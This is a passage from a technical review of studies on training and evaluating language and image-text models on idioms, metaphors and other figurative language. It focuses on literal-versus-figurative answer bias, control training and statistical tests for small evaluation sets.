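GPT-4 did about as well as the best Llama model, but Mi and colleagues set its result aside because GPT-4 had written the literal sentences. The "accuracy" they report for each kind of sentence can't be the percentage labelled correctly, because Flan-T5-Small labelled every literal sentence correctly but has a literal "accuracy" of 66.7. That figure matches the F1 score of a model that always answers "literal", since F1 also penalizes false alarms.

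Most of the weaker models heavily favour the answer "figurative". Llama 2 (70B) got every figurative use right for 93% of the expressions, but every literal use right for only 25%. On a test with only figurative sentences, it would have looked better than Llama 3.1, which is clearly the stronger model. Almheiri and colleagues found the same bias in much newer models.

Mi and colleagues take the drop from accuracy to strict consistency as a sign that models do not use context effectively, but this goes too far for the best models. Each expression has about five sentences on average, so a model that got 88% of sentences right, with randomly scattered errors, would get all of them right for only about 53% of expressions. Llama 3.1 got 60%. Since the phrase is the same in its literal and figurative uses, a model that ignored context would get half of the sentences right, so the large models must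 be using a good deal of it.

The scores also varied a lot with the prompt. Across the three wordings, GPT-3.5 Turbo's strict consistency had a standard deviation of 16 points. Adding one solved example raised GPT-4o from 49% to 64%, but for Flan-T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, it cut the share of expressions whose figurative uses were all answered correctly from 64% to 2%, while the literal share rose from 59% to 99%. If one example can shift a model's default answer that far, a thousand training examples of one kind surely can too.

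Mi and colleagues estimated how common each idiom is from 52 billion words of web text. In nine of the thirteen models, they found no consistent link between frequency and overall accuracy. The models tended to do better on the literal uses of common phrases and worse on their figurative uses, and the two effects largely cancelled out. The researchers suggest that models have seen common phrases used both ways and fall back on the literal reading, but they didn't test this. The Llama models also did better on sentences to which they assigned higher probability, especially literal ones. The Flan-T5 models showed either no such pattern or the opposite one.

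Sentence length is one surface cue in DICE that still matters for training studies. The literal sentences average 15 words and the figurative ones 28, because GPT-4 wrote the literal sentences and the figurative ones come from existing text. A model fine-tuned on part of DICE could learn to treat short sentences as literal, which a model with no special training has no reason to do.

A gain on figurative uses should be judged alongside accuracy on literal uses of the same phrases. Suppose a model correctly labels 60% of figurative uses and 85% of literal uses before figurative training, and 75% and 72% afterward. It has gained 15 points on figurative uses but lost 13 on literal ones.

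| Invented model | Figurative uses | Literal uses | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 85 | 72.5 |
| After figurative training | 75 | 72 | 73.5 |

Before training, the model answered "figurative" for 60% of the figurative sentences and 15% of the literal ones. Afterwards, it did so for 75% and 28%. A paper that tested only figurative sentences would report a gain of 15 points, but mean accuracy across figurative and literal sentences rose by only one point, from 72.5% to 73.5%. The other 14 points came from the model answering "figurative" more often overall, 51.5% of the time instead of 37.5%, rather than from telling the two uses apart better.

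The shift might still be useful. If 80% of the uses in some text were figurative, this model's accuracy there would rise from 65% to about 74%. But that gain would come from a better guess about what people usually mean rather than from reading the context.

### Finding the same meaning in different words

*IdioLink* (Golan Hashiloni, Fadlon and colleagues, May 2026) combines rewording with literal uses of the same phrase. It covers 107 English idioms that people regularly use both literally and figuratively, with 10,700 short texts and 2,140 queries written by Gemini models. Of the 100 texts for each idiom, 40 use the phrase literally, 20 use it figuratively, 20 copy the figurative texts but replace the idiom with an explanation, and 20 express the same idea independently, without the idiom. For a figurative query, the correct results are the 60 texts that share the phrase's figurative meaning,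 and for a literal query, they are the 40 literal texts.

The researchers tested 24 embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar two texts are. The main score, R-precision, is the share of correct texts among the top 60 results for a figurative query and the top 40 for a literal one. With plain queries and no special training, the best model scored 37.5% and most scored below 25%. BM25, a standard search formula that only counts matching words, scored 36.0%, higher than all but one of the models. The models' scores rose by 22 points on average, and the best reached 59.1%, when the query came with an instruction naming the phrase and the researchers used only the numbers for the phrase itself, calculated in context.

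The 59% score should be compared with 50%, which a program could reach by finding every text that contains the phrase and ignoring its meaning. It would retrieve 60 texts, 40 literal and 20 figurative, so a third of its results would be right for a figurative query and two thirds for a literal one, an average of 50%. BM25 scored 49.2% when it searched for the phrase alone. Only scores clearly above 50% therefore require any grasp of meaning.

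Golan Hashiloni and colleagues also fine-tuned five models on queries about 22 of the idioms. The training pulled each query towards a text with the same meaning and pushed it away from texts that used the same phrase in the other sense and from texts about other idioms. They then tested the models on 75 idioms that were not in the training data. The table shows R-precision in percent.

| Model | Whole sentence, before | Whole sentence, after | Phrase in context, before | Phrase in context, after |
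|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 18.3 | 42.1 | 40.9 | 51.8 |
| E5 | 20.0 | 55.4 | 30.2 | 58.6 |
| BGE-M3 | 22.5 | 51.4 | 30.1 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3-Embedding (0.6B) | 15.7 | 46.0 | 28.4 | 51.3 |
| DRAMA (1B) | 19.7 | 50.3 | 52.0 | 60.7 |

The models improved a lot on idioms they had not trained on, so the training taught them something that carries over. Much of what they learned may have been to focus on the phrase instead of the sentence's general topic, since most of the new scores are close to what a search for the phrase would get if it ignored meaning. Scores of 59% and 61% suggest some further ability to tell the two senses apart. Breaking the scores down by the four kinds of text would show how much. Golan Hashiloni and colleagues warn that models may exploit shortcuts in machine-written data like theirs.

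### Ordinary literal tasks and control training

Comparing literal and figurative items within one test can't reveal whether some quite different training would have produced the same gain. Control training deals with this. Researchers take a second copy of the model and train it on the same amount of non-figurative data in the same format. If $A_0$ is the accuracy of the original model, $A_{\text{fig}}$ its accuracy after figurative training and $A_{\text{control}}$ its accuracy after control training, then

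$$\text{net gain} = (A_{\text{fig}} - A_0) - (A_{\text{control}} - A_0)$$

$A_0$ cancels out, so the net gain is the difference between the two trained models' scores, provided that all three scores come from the same items. Suppose that control training brings the invented model to 66% on figurative uses and 84% on literal ones. The net gain is then 9 points on figurative uses and −12 points on literal ones. The average is −1.5 points, so the one-point improvement in the mean disappears when figurative training is compared with the control.

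Attia and colleagues compared their poetry training with control training on Arabic grammar questions. The four models gained an average of 2.3 points on 150 Egyptian idioms after poetry training and lost 2.4 after control training, which would make the net gain 4.7 points. But the control scores can't come from the same 150 idioms, because one of them, 80.31%, would mean about 120.5 correct answers. All twelve control scores fit a test with 325 items. If the researchers scored the control on a different set, we can't learn anything by subtracting one result from the other. On proverbs, where the numbers fit the same 198 items, the net gain was 1.9 points, and the gain from poetry training alone was too small to distinguish from chance.

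The control also differed in format. Models trained on poetry learned to explain poems, while the control models learned to give answers to exam questions. Training the control models on explanations of literal passages would be a closer match.

Attia and colleagues also used a quiz about Arab culture, which serves as a check on abilities outside figurative language. Poetry training left the average score unchanged. The control training raised it in all four models, by 2.4 points on average, so the control data taught the models something too. Averages can also hide changes in individual answers. After training on poetry or proverbs, 185 answers went from wrong to right and 189 from right to wrong.

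### When is a gain bigger than chance?

A training study normally tests the same items before and after training, so researchers can compare the two answers to each item. Let $d_i$ be 1 if training corrected the answer to item $i$, −1 if it made a correct answer wrong, and 0 if nothing changed. The gain is the average of the $d_i$. Researchers can use a paired bootstrap to estimate how much the gain depends on the particular items tested. They draw a random set of the same size from the test items, allowing repeats, and recalculate the average. After about 10,000 rounds, the middle 95% of these averages form an interval for the true gain. If the interval includes zero, the training may have had no effect.

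McNemar's test counts only the items whose answer flipped, because the others carry no information about a difference. Say $b$ items went from right to wrong and $c$ from wrong to right. If training had no real effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact test, which *Lost in the Request* (2026) sets out in a study of email agents, gives the probability of a split at least this lopsided:

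$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

Researchers usually call a result significant if $p$ is below 0.05. With many flips, they can instead use the approximation $\chi^2 = (|b-c|-1)^2/(b+c)$. The software library in *evalci* (2026) switches to it at 25 flips.

Suppose a model gets 8 more of 150 idioms right after training, a gain of 5.3 points. If it corrected 9 answers and spoiled 1, then $p = 0.02$, but if it corrected 14 and spoiled 6, the same gain has $p = 0.12$. *Lost in the Request* explains that the bootstrap can mislead when only a few answers flip, because it treats a handful of changes in the same direction as a stable average. Attia and colleagues therefore relied on McNemar's test whenever fewer than ten answers changed.

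Small tests can only detect large gains. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the smallest gain that a test with $N$ items has an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 0.05 threshold:

$$\delta = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma_D}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Here $\sigma_D$ is the standard deviation of the $d_i$. If a share $f$ of the answers flip, it is slightly less than $\sqrt{f}$, so the smallest detectable gain is about $2.8\sqrt{f/N}$. In percentage points:

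| Share of answers that flip | 150 items | 200 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| 20% | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| 33% | 13 | 11 | 5 |

In Kotawala's example, telling a model that scores 60% from one that scores 65% takes 1,028 items. Establishing a gain of 2 points would take almost 2,000 items, even if only a tenth of the answers flipped between right and wrong. Card and colleagues estimated that an experiment on WNLI, a language test with 147 items, could reliably detect only an improvement of more than 5 points over the best system at the time.

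In the Arabic study, Attia and colleagues tested each model three times, with the answer options in a different order each time. After poetry training, Llama 3.1 (8B) gained 10.0, 8.0 and 2.7 points on the 150 idioms, and only the 10-point gain was significant. The 8-point gain was a net increase of 12 correct answers, which fell short of significance because more than 30 answers must have flipped between right and wrong. Across all models and training sets, 5 of the 72 individual tests were significant, and chance alone would produce between 3 and 4.

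Pooling all four models gives a more precise estimate. Attia and colleagues resampled whole idioms rather than single answers, because the twelve answers about one idiom are not independent. The 2.3-point gain had an interval from 0.4 to 4.3 points, with $p = 0.02$. But it was the only significant result out of eight pooled comparisons. If none of the training had an effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a 16% chance of at least one result that strong.

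Small tests also exaggerate the gains they detect, as Card and colleagues point out, because only an unusually large difference can reach statistical significance. Llama's significant run was the best of its three, and the average gain across all three was 6.9 points.

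## Does training on a figurative task raise scores on that task?

Most researchers train a model on part of a dataset and test it on the rest. Scores then usually rise a lot, in one case by more than 50 points. The gains are much smaller, or disappear, in some tests where the figurative reading can be wrong, and in the one study that also trained a model on literal text. Attia and colleagues set a harder test by training models on poetry and testing them on idioms, and found gains of a few points. Much of this evidence dates from 2021 to 2023 and concerns models far weaker than today's, so the scores are out of date, but how they changed with training is still useful.

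### Metaphors with opposite meanings

Fig-QA's metaphors come in pairs with opposite meanings, such as "Her commitment is as sturdy as oak" and "Her commitment is as sturdy as plywood". For each sentence, the model chooses whether it means that she was committed or uncommitted. Crowd workers wrote the metaphors to be unusual, so a model is unlikely to have seen many of them in pretraining.

*Testing the Ability of Language Models to Interpret Figurative Language* covers two kinds of model. Those in the GPT family predict the next word, so they can take the test without any training on it. The researchers calculated how probable the model finds the metaphor followed by each reading, adjusted for length. Call the result $p_{\text{right}}$ for the correct reading and $p_{\text{wrong}}$ for the other one. The two numbers give a "forward probability":

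$$\text{forward probability} = \frac{p_{\text{right}}}{p_{\text{right}} + p_{\text{wrong}}}$$

If the model assigns the oak sentence followed by "She was committed" three times the probability of the same sentence followed by "She was uncommitted", the forward probability is 0.75. Anything above 0.5 counts as a correct answer.

BERT and RoBERTa learn by filling in blanks, and this formula doesn't work for them. The researchers first trained them on WinoGrande, a set of two-choice commonsense questions, and used the resulting Fig-QA score as the starting point. RoBERTa's "zero-shot" score of 66.2% is therefore a score after training on a different task. These are the percentages of correct answers:

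| Model | Before training on Fig-QA | After, column "L" | After, column "XL" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 53.9 | 54.8 | 62.7 |
| GPT-neo (1.3B) | 56.9 | 70.0 | 72.0 |
| GPT-3 Ada | 59.1 | 69.2 | 73.6 |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 62.9 | 74.0 | 77.3 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 65.4 | 79.0 | 81.9 |
| BERT | 58.1 | 83.2 | 85.7 |
| RoBERTa | 66.2 | 89.2 | 90.3 |

Ten volunteers, half of them non-native English speakers, scored 94.4% without seeing any training examples. The largest GPT-3 model, Davinci, scored 68.4% before training, and the researchers couldn't afford to fine-tune it.

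The paper doesn't make clear how much training data each column represents. It lists training sets of 200 metaphors (small), 1,458 (medium) and 8,016 (large), but no "XL". According to one passage, all the models were trained on the small set; according to another, BERT and RoBERTa were trained on the medium set. Most likely "L" means 1,458 metaphors and "XL" means 8,016. If so, RoBERTa gained 23 points from the first 1,458 metaphors and one more point from the next 6,558. That looks more like RoBERTa learning to apply what it had learned in pretraining than learning about metaphors example by example.

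Prompting helped less than training. Putting "that is to say" between the metaphor and its interpretation added one or two points, and including solved examples in the prompt generally didn't help. With training, GPT-neo improved by 14 points on metaphors that rely on knowledge of everyday objects and by 17 on visual ones, but by only 8 on those that rely on cultural knowledge, such as a comparison with the 2019 film of *Cats*. Each cultural reference is a separate fact, so training on one does little to help with the next.

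The paired design also showed that the GPT models tended to choose whichever reading was more probable as a sentence on its own, regardless of the metaphor. A model that does this gives the same answer for oak and for plywood, so it gets exactly one of them right. Before training, the probability of a reading given the metaphor correlated with the probability of the reading alone at 0.81 for GPT-2, 0.79 for GPT-neo and 0.74 for GPT-3. Training lowered these correlations to 0.68, 0.67 and 0.42, a large drop only for GPT-3. RoBERTa and BERT may have done better partly because they were trained on both readings of each metaphor, while the GPT models were trained only on the correct one.

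A stricter score counts a pair only if the model gets both metaphors right. On this score, RoBERTa reached 80.4% after training and BERT 70.6%, compared with 89.7% for people. RoBERTa therefore trails people by about 9 points, instead of 4 or 5 on the less strict score. Curie rose from 17.4% to 50.0%, and GPT-neo stayed at 10.3%.

The GPT figures, however, are inconsistent. If both answers are right in a share $b$ of the pairs, at most $(1+b)/2$ of all answers can be right, because each remaining pair has at most one right answer. GPT-neo got both answers right in 10.3% of pairs, which limits its accuracy to about 55%, but its reported accuracy after training is at least 70%. The two scores can't describe the same answers, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. RoBERTa's and people's figures are consistent, so their smaller drops are more trustworthy.

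### What follows from an idiom

In Fig-QA, the figurative reading is always right. In *IMPLI*, Stowe, Utama and Gurevych (2022) also included sentence pairs in which it is wrong. They trained RoBERTa models on ordinary NLI, then tested whether the models could tell if a literal sentence follows from one that contains an idiom. For example, "Jamie was pissed off this afternoon" implies that Jamie was irritated. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the two sizes of RoBERTa before any training on idioms.

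| Idiom pairs | RoBERTa base | RoBERTa large |
|---|---|---|
| Follows: correct definition, automatic pairs | 84.8 | 86.6 |
| Follows: correct paraphrase, written by hand | 89.0 | 88.9 |
| Doesn't follow: definition replaces a phrase used literally | 53.9 | 53.6 |
| Doesn't follow: invented wrong definition | 40.9 | 41.8 |
| Doesn't follow: opposite of the definition | 77.1 | 77.7 |
| Doesn't follow: wrong reading, written by hand | 31.1 | 34.8 |

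The models got only about half of the idiom pairs right when the second sentence didn't follow from the first. For example, "There's a marina down in the docks" doesn't imply that there is a marina under scrutiny. The models did worst on the hand-written wrong readings, such as the claim that "The old girl finally kicked the bucket" means she kicked the bucket on the right. The two sentences in a pair usually share most of their words, and Stowe and colleagues found that the models tended to answer "follows" when the overlap was high. This tendency probably also accounts for some of their 85% to 89% score on correct definitions. Metaphors were much easier for the models, which scored between 82% and 95% whether or not the second sentence followed from the first.

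Stowe and colleagues then added idiom pairs to the ordinary NLI training data in stages, always testing on idioms they had left out. Accuracy rose only slightly, and it levelled off just above chance on pairs whose second sentence doesn't follow from the first. The mix of training data may be part of the reason, since 70% of the 23,654 automatic idiom pairs are labelled "follows" and only 886 come from sentences that use the phrase literally. But they also tried adding only pairs that don't follow, and reported no setting that solved the problem.

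*FLUTE* compares figurative training with literal training, which few of these studies do. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of T5, a Google model with 3 billion parameters, to decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts another and to explain the answer. One copy trained on 7,035 FLUTE examples, and the other on 366,603 literal examples from e-SNLI, an older dataset of sentence pairs with explanations. They then tested both copies on FLUTE's test set. Crowd workers rated how well a sample of the explanations justified the answers, and the table shows these ratings on a scale from 0 to 100.

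| Figure of speech | Correct labels, literal training (%) | Correct labels, FLUTE training (%) | Explanation rating, literal training | Explanation rating, FLUTE training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 60.6 | 91.6 | 34.2 | 85.3 |
| Simile | 61.2 | 62.8 | 43.6 | 84.9 |
| Metaphor | 81.8 | 73.3 | 55.3 | 80.2 |
| Idiom | 84.8 | 79.2 | 60.9 | 83.1 |

On the labels, figurative training clearly helped only with sarcasm. The test has just 250 items for each of the other types, so the loss of about 14 correct answers on idioms could be due to chance, and the loss of about 21 on metaphors perhaps could be too. Sarcasm makes up half of the test, so the overall score rises by 13 points, from about 68% to 82%, even though the other three types together got worse. The overall score is therefore misleading as a measure of figurative understanding in general. The literal training set was also about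 fifty times larger, so the comparison isn't matched and may favor the literal copy on the labels.

The explanations, however, improved for every type. The copy with literal training often filled in a template of the form "if A then not B", while the FLUTE copy usually wrote what the figure of speech meant. Part of this difference is style, since FLUTE's own explanations state the meaning. But the model must also have learned the meanings. *Sign of the Times* (2024) reports that none of the 69 idioms in FLUTE's test set appear among the 479 in its training set, so a correct definition of a test idiom must come mostly from pretraining. FLUTE training seems to have taught the model to state meanings it had already learned.

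A system in a 2022 competition combined literal and figurative training, and improved on the T5 result. It trained on e-SNLI, then IMPLI, then FLUTE. *Sign of the Times* calculates its F1 score on the FLUTE idioms as 0.952. With equal numbers of the two labels, that is roughly comparable to 95% accuracy, well above the 79% for the copy trained only on FLUTE and the 85% for the copy with only literal training.

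### Continuing a story

In *It's not Rocket Science*, the model reads a story of about 80 words that ends with an idiom or a simile, and chooses which of two continuations makes more sense. In one story, a boxer admits that he took a thousand dollars to lose a fight, and a gangster calls the sum "chicken feed". In the better continuation, the boxer is advised to hold out for more the next time he sells his honour.

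After training on a little over 3,000 examples each of idioms and similes, RoBERTa scored 82.0% on idioms and 80.4% on similes. GPT-3 scored 60.2% and 62.4% with no examples in its prompt, and 54.1% and 51.7% with six. People scored 92% and 95%. A version of RoBERTa that also received commonsense statements from another model, such as what the objects in an idiom are used for, scored 83.5% on idioms.

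The researchers trained another copy of RoBERTa on the continuations alone, without the stories. It scored 65.0% on idioms and 67.9% on similes. Guessing would give about 50%, so the continuations account for roughly half of the fully trained model's gain over guessing. The test also can't show whether training made the model too likely to read phrases figuratively, because the researchers removed the twelve stories that used a phrase literally, such as "run a mile" for a race.

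Writing a continuation is harder than choosing one. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the same stories, and crowd workers judged 56% of its continuations plausible for idioms and 60% for similes, compared with 80% and 88% for continuations written by people. Adding commonsense statements about the story raised the figure for idioms to 68%. When this improved model failed on an idiom, its continuation contradicted the idiom's meaning 72% of the time. For example, after a sentence that described two characters as "thick as thieves", meaning close friends, it wrote that they would always be looking for opportunities to steal. Each of these percentages comes from only 50 stories, but the example shows that the model could still fall back on the literal words after training on thousands of examples of figurative use.

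### Choosing the right picture

Models that match pictures with text read too many phrases literally, unlike the chatbots that read too many figuratively. In *IRFL*, Yosef, Bitton and Shahaf (2023) gave models a figurative phrase and four pictures. One picture showed the figurative meaning, one or two showed objects from the phrase, and the rest were random. For "ruffle someone's feathers", the tempting wrong answer is a picture of feathers.

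They used CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a picture and a text fit together. Given only the idiom, one version of CLIP chose correctly 5% of the time, far below the 25% expected from guessing. They left CLIP unchanged and trained a small classifier on its output, using 4,790 pictures and none of the test idioms. These are the percentages of correct choices:

| Input and type of correct picture | CLIP without training | With trained classifier |
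|---|---|---|
| Idiom alone, figurative picture | 5 | 46.2 |
| Idiom and definition, figurative picture | 16 | 58 |
| Idiom alone, picture both figurative and literal | 36 | 41.1 |
| Idiom and definition, picture both figurative and literal | 41 | 49 |

The last two rows cover pictures that show both the literal and figurative meanings, such as someone touching wood while crossing their fingers for "touch wood". CLIP did better on these before training because it could match the literal part, and training added only 5 to 8 points. There were only 65 of these questions, so the gains represent just a few more correct answers.

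A score of 46% doesn't necessarily show much new understanding, because a model that rejected every picture of an object from the phrase and guessed among the rest would score between 33% and 50%. Yosef and colleagues found that literal pictures made up 96% of wrong choices before training and 41% afterwards, so the classifier learned to avoid them. Much of CLIP's poor performance before training came from a bias toward literal pictures, since it could already connect many idioms with the right pictures. When the three wrong answers were all random, the same version chose correctly 38% of the time from the idiom alone and 67% of the time when it also had the definition.

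Siddiqui (2026), in *Semantic Contrastive Adaptation for Multimodal Figurative Language Understanding*, a paper from the ACL student workshop in July, attacks this bias directly. The method trains a LoRA add-on for CLIP with triples that consist of a phrase $p$, a picture of its figurative meaning $I^{\text{fig}}$ and a picture of its literal meaning $I^{\text{lit}}$. Writing $s(p, I)$ for the similarity that CLIP assigns to a phrase and a picture, training tries to reduce

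$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{s(p, I^{\text{fig}})/\tau}}{e^{s(p, I^{\text{fig}})/\tau} + e^{s(p, I^{\text{lit}})/\tau}}$$

The fraction is the probability of choosing the figurative picture over the literal one. If CLIP rates the two equally, the fraction is a half and the loss is about 0.69. The loss falls towards zero as CLIP favours the figurative picture more strongly, and grows without limit as it favours the literal one more strongly. The temperature $\tau$ sets how much a given difference in similarity affects the fraction. Siddiqui chose the literal pictures that the original CLIP matched most strongly with each phrase, so that the model trained on its worst mistakes.

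On the IRFL test, training raised CLIP's score on idioms from 16% to 72%. Siddiqui gives the starting score as 22%, but that is the score of a larger version of CLIP than the one trained. The 72% came from the best of ten placements of the add-on, and the worst reached 63%. The trained model scored 48% on metaphors and 62% on similes that leave the shared quality unstated, while people scored 97% or more on all three types. Adding related concepts to the text, without training, left the idiom score at about 22%, which fits the view that CLIP's main problem was its preference for literal pictures.

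The loss never rewards the model for matching a literal phrase with a literal picture. Siddiqui aimed to preserve CLIP's general ability to connect words and pictures, and this kind of add-on limits how much the model can change. But the paper reports no test of literal recognition after training, so we don't know whether the model would still choose a picture of a frozen lake for a sentence about breaking the ice on a pond.

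Siddiqui also built FIGMENT, a test with 249 idioms in Hindi, Arabic, French, Chinese and Spanish. Each idiom has one literal and one figurative picture, and the model has to choose the figurative one, so guessing scores 50%. The comparison models, which had no figurative training, are mCLIP, a multilingual relative of CLIP, and BLIP-2, another picture-and-text model. The last column, calculated from the mCLIP results, shows the score from always picking the picture that mCLIP rated lower.

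| Language | Idioms | mCLIP (%) | BLIP-2 (%) | CLIP trained on English figures of speech (%) | Opposite of mCLIP's choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 49 | 4.1 | 46.9 | 73.5 | 95.9 |
| Chinese | 44 | 20.5 | 36.4 | 72.7 | 79.5 |
| Spanish | 39 | 18.0 | 43.6 | 84.6 | 82.1 |
| Hindi | 70 | 28.8 | 53.7 | 68.7 | 71.2 |
| Arabic | 47 | 23.4 | 57.5 | 72.3 | 76.6 |

The trained model beat both comparison models in every language, and Siddiqui concludes that the training generalizes across languages. But reversing mCLIP's choices would have beaten the trained model in four of the five languages, so a model can do well on FIGMENT by rejecting literal pictures, without knowing any idioms. The test also doesn't compare the trained model with the same version of CLIP before training, which would be the most useful comparison.

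### Finding the idiom in a sentence

Researchers have used a similar loss to train models to mark the words that form an idiom. Matheny, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Span Modeling for Idiomaticity and Figurative Language Detection with Span Contrastive Loss*, fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa to label every word of a sentence as part of an idiom or not. To the usual loss for wrong labels they added one that compares whole phrases:

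$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log \frac{\sum_{p \in P(i)} e^{\ell_{ip}}}{\sum_{j \neq i} e^{\ell_{ij}}}$$

Here $\ell_{ij}$ is the similarity between the model's representations of phrases $i$ and $j$, divided by a temperature, and $P(i)$ is the set of phrases with the same label as phrase $i$. For example, the loss for "saw the light" in "The skeptic finally saw the light" falls when the model represents the phrase more like "jump through hoops", another idiom, and less like "saw the light" in a sentence about an actual light. A second version of the loss double-counts the five most similar phrases with a different label, so that a literal use of an idiom's words weighs more than an unrelated phrase. The researchers averaged the two versions.

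On MAGPIE, the large English idiom collection, BERT labelled every word correctly in 94.8% of sentences, compared with the previous best of 93.0% from the same group's earlier work. The contrastive loss may have contributed little to this gain. Matheny and colleagues tried eleven weights for it, from 0 to 1, and the best weight for BERT on MAGPIE was only 0.1. On PIFL-OSCAR, their largest collection, the best weight was 0, so the models did best without the new loss.

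This test does include literal uses, which the model has to leave unmarked to get a sentence right. But the main score combines literal and figurative sentences, and most literal uses in MAGPIE change the form of the phrase, which a model can learn to detect. The score also comes from a random split, so the same idioms can appear in training and test sentences. On five other collections, the model that scored 94.8% got between 15% and 55% of sentences right, although the researchers had adapted the labels in two of them for this evaluation.

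### What a gain on the same task establishes

A gain on new items from the same dataset shows that the model can learn the task from its training data. That may be enough for someone who needs that task done, such as finding idioms in text similar to MAGPIE. The gain also shows that the earlier score underestimated what the model could do, which matters when a paper claims, based on a zero-shot test, that a model "fails" at figurative language.

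A higher score after training reveals little about where the ability came from. A model that improves on idioms absent from its training data can't have learned their definitions from that data. It must have already known something about them, learned to use the context, or learned a rule that happens to suit the dataset, such as "avoid the literal picture". Existing knowledge will help outside the test if the model can use it, but a rule against literal answers will cause errors wherever the literal answer is right.

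None of the picture studies included literal uses of the same phrases or control training, both of which would help to tell these explanations apart. FLUTE comes closest to including control training, and in that study the advantage on labels appeared only for sarcasm.

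## Do the gains carry over to new expressions, other figures of speech and other languages?

If training builds a general skill, scores should also rise on idioms that were not in the training data, on other figures of speech and in other languages. Models trained to spot idioms do fairly well on new English ones, but they do much better when given a few examples of the test idioms. Evidence that training on one figure of speech helps with another is weak. The best-known positive result, a gain of 2.3 points on Arabic idioms after training on poetry, comes mostly from one of the four models tested.

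### Idioms that were not in the training data

*AStitchInLanguageModels* (Tayyar Madabushi, Gow-Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a dataset of 4,558 English sentences containing 223 noun compounds and 1,872 Portuguese sentences containing 113. Many of the compounds can be used idiomatically or literally. "Gold mine", for example, can describe search data that is valuable for marketing or an actual mine. The model labels each sentence as idiomatic or not.

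The researchers varied how much the training data revealed about the test idioms. In the hardest setting, the models had trained on the same task with other idioms. The researchers call this "zero-shot", but "unseen" is a better name here. The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. Guessing would score roughly 0.5.

| What the training data contained | English | Portuguese |
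|---|---|---|
| Other idioms only (unseen) | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| One example of each use of the test idioms | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| One to four examples of each meaning of the test idioms | 0.97 | 0.94 |

Training on other idioms gave the model most of what it needed in English but very little in Portuguese, perhaps because the Portuguese training set was smaller and the model had seen less Portuguese in pretraining. With a handful of examples, the model did nearly as well in Portuguese as in English, which looks more like learning particular phrases than learning about idioms in general.

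These scores also depend on showing the model the phrase separately, next to the sentence. Without the separate phrase, the English score with one example of each use fell from 0.87 to 0.75. The researchers think the phrase helps the model focus on the right words. Showing it separately would also make it easier to match a test sentence with a training example of the same phrase.

*SemEval-2022 Task 2* (Tayyar Madabushi, Gow-Smith and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a competition with 25 teams. The organizers wrote a new test with 50 compounds in each language and added Galician, which is closely related to Portuguese. The unseen setting had 4,491 training sentences, none in Galician, so a good Galician score required transfer to both new idioms and a new language. As a baseline, the organizers fine-tuned multilingual BERT on the same data.

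| Setting | System | English | Portuguese | Galician | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen idioms | Baseline | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Unseen idioms | Best team | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| One example of each use | Baseline | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| One example of each use | Best team | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The winning score on unseen idioms shows that strong transfer was possible, but it was unusual. The runner-up scored 0.75 in Galician, and nine of the 20 teams scored below 0.6. The winners changed which words they hid from the model during pretraining and enlarged the training data, for example by translating sentences into another language and back. Ordinary fine-tuning was much less effective. A team that used dictionaries and translations but none of the training data scored 0.66 overall, slightly above the baseline.

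One example of each use raised the baseline by 21 points overall and by 31 in Galician. Part of this gain probably comes from compounds with only one use in the data, because a model could label all their sentences correctly by remembering a single example, without reading the context. The organizers added one idiomatic and one literal example of each compound "where available", which came to 349 examples for 250 compounds. If every compound had at least one example, only 99 had both kinds, as did just 13 of 50 in Galician. Some compounds probably have only one use in the data, since *Sign of the Times* points out that the collection includes fully literal ones such as "insurance company".

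Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues conclude that methods which work on unseen idioms fail on familiar ones, and vice versa, but the team rankings show more overlap between the two abilities. One team came second on familiar idioms, which had training examples, and near the bottom on unseen ones. But the winner on unseen idioms came fifth on familiar ones, and the winner on familiar idioms came fourth on unseen ones.

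All of these models are several years old. In the IdioLink test from May 2026, training also improved search models on idioms left out of the training data, but mostly to about the level of a search that ignores meaning.

### Teaching the meanings of some idioms and testing others

Labelled sentences give a model little information about what an idiom means. *IEKG* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gave models that information directly. Three students wrote 56,315 short statements about 1,229 English idioms, covering causes, effects, intentions and other everyday inferences. For "PersonX buys the farm", which means that the person dies, one entry gives the intention as "to pass away peacefully". ATOMIC, an older general collection, gives it as "to grow crop and earn a living".

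The researchers trained BART, a small language model, to complete these statements for 983 of the idioms and tested it on the other 246. They compared its answers with the students' using METEOR, a measure of overlap in wording that runs from 0 to 1. It scored 0.35 on the new idioms, compared with 0.13 for a BART trained on ATOMIC. It scored 0.42 on new types of question about idioms it had trained on. Human raters scored its answers almost the same for new and familiar idioms, at 1.64 and 1.65 on a scale from 1 (always or often true) to 4 (invalid), compared with 2.12 for the ATOMIC model. The raters had also written the training data, and they rated only 100 answers from each group.

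The training data couldn't have taught the model what the 246 new idioms mean, so the model must have known something about them from pretraining or guessed from their words. The training seems mainly to have taught it to give the figurative meaning, in the right style. Training on ATOMIC taught the other model to give the literal meaning of some idioms, which makes it a poor stand-in for a BART with no such training.

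Zeng and colleagues also tested whether this knowledge helps with other tasks. They trained BART to fill in blanks in sentences made from the statements, then trained it on IMPLI's automatically created idiom pairs. For a BART model also trained on ordinary NLI, adding the idiom statements raised accuracy on IMPLI's hand-written pairs from 78.0% to 83.8%. The gain came from pairs whose second sentence relies on a wrong reading of the idiom and so does not follow from the first, where accuracy rose from 35% to 68%. Accuracy fell from 81% to 77% on pairs that use the opposite of the idiom's meaning.

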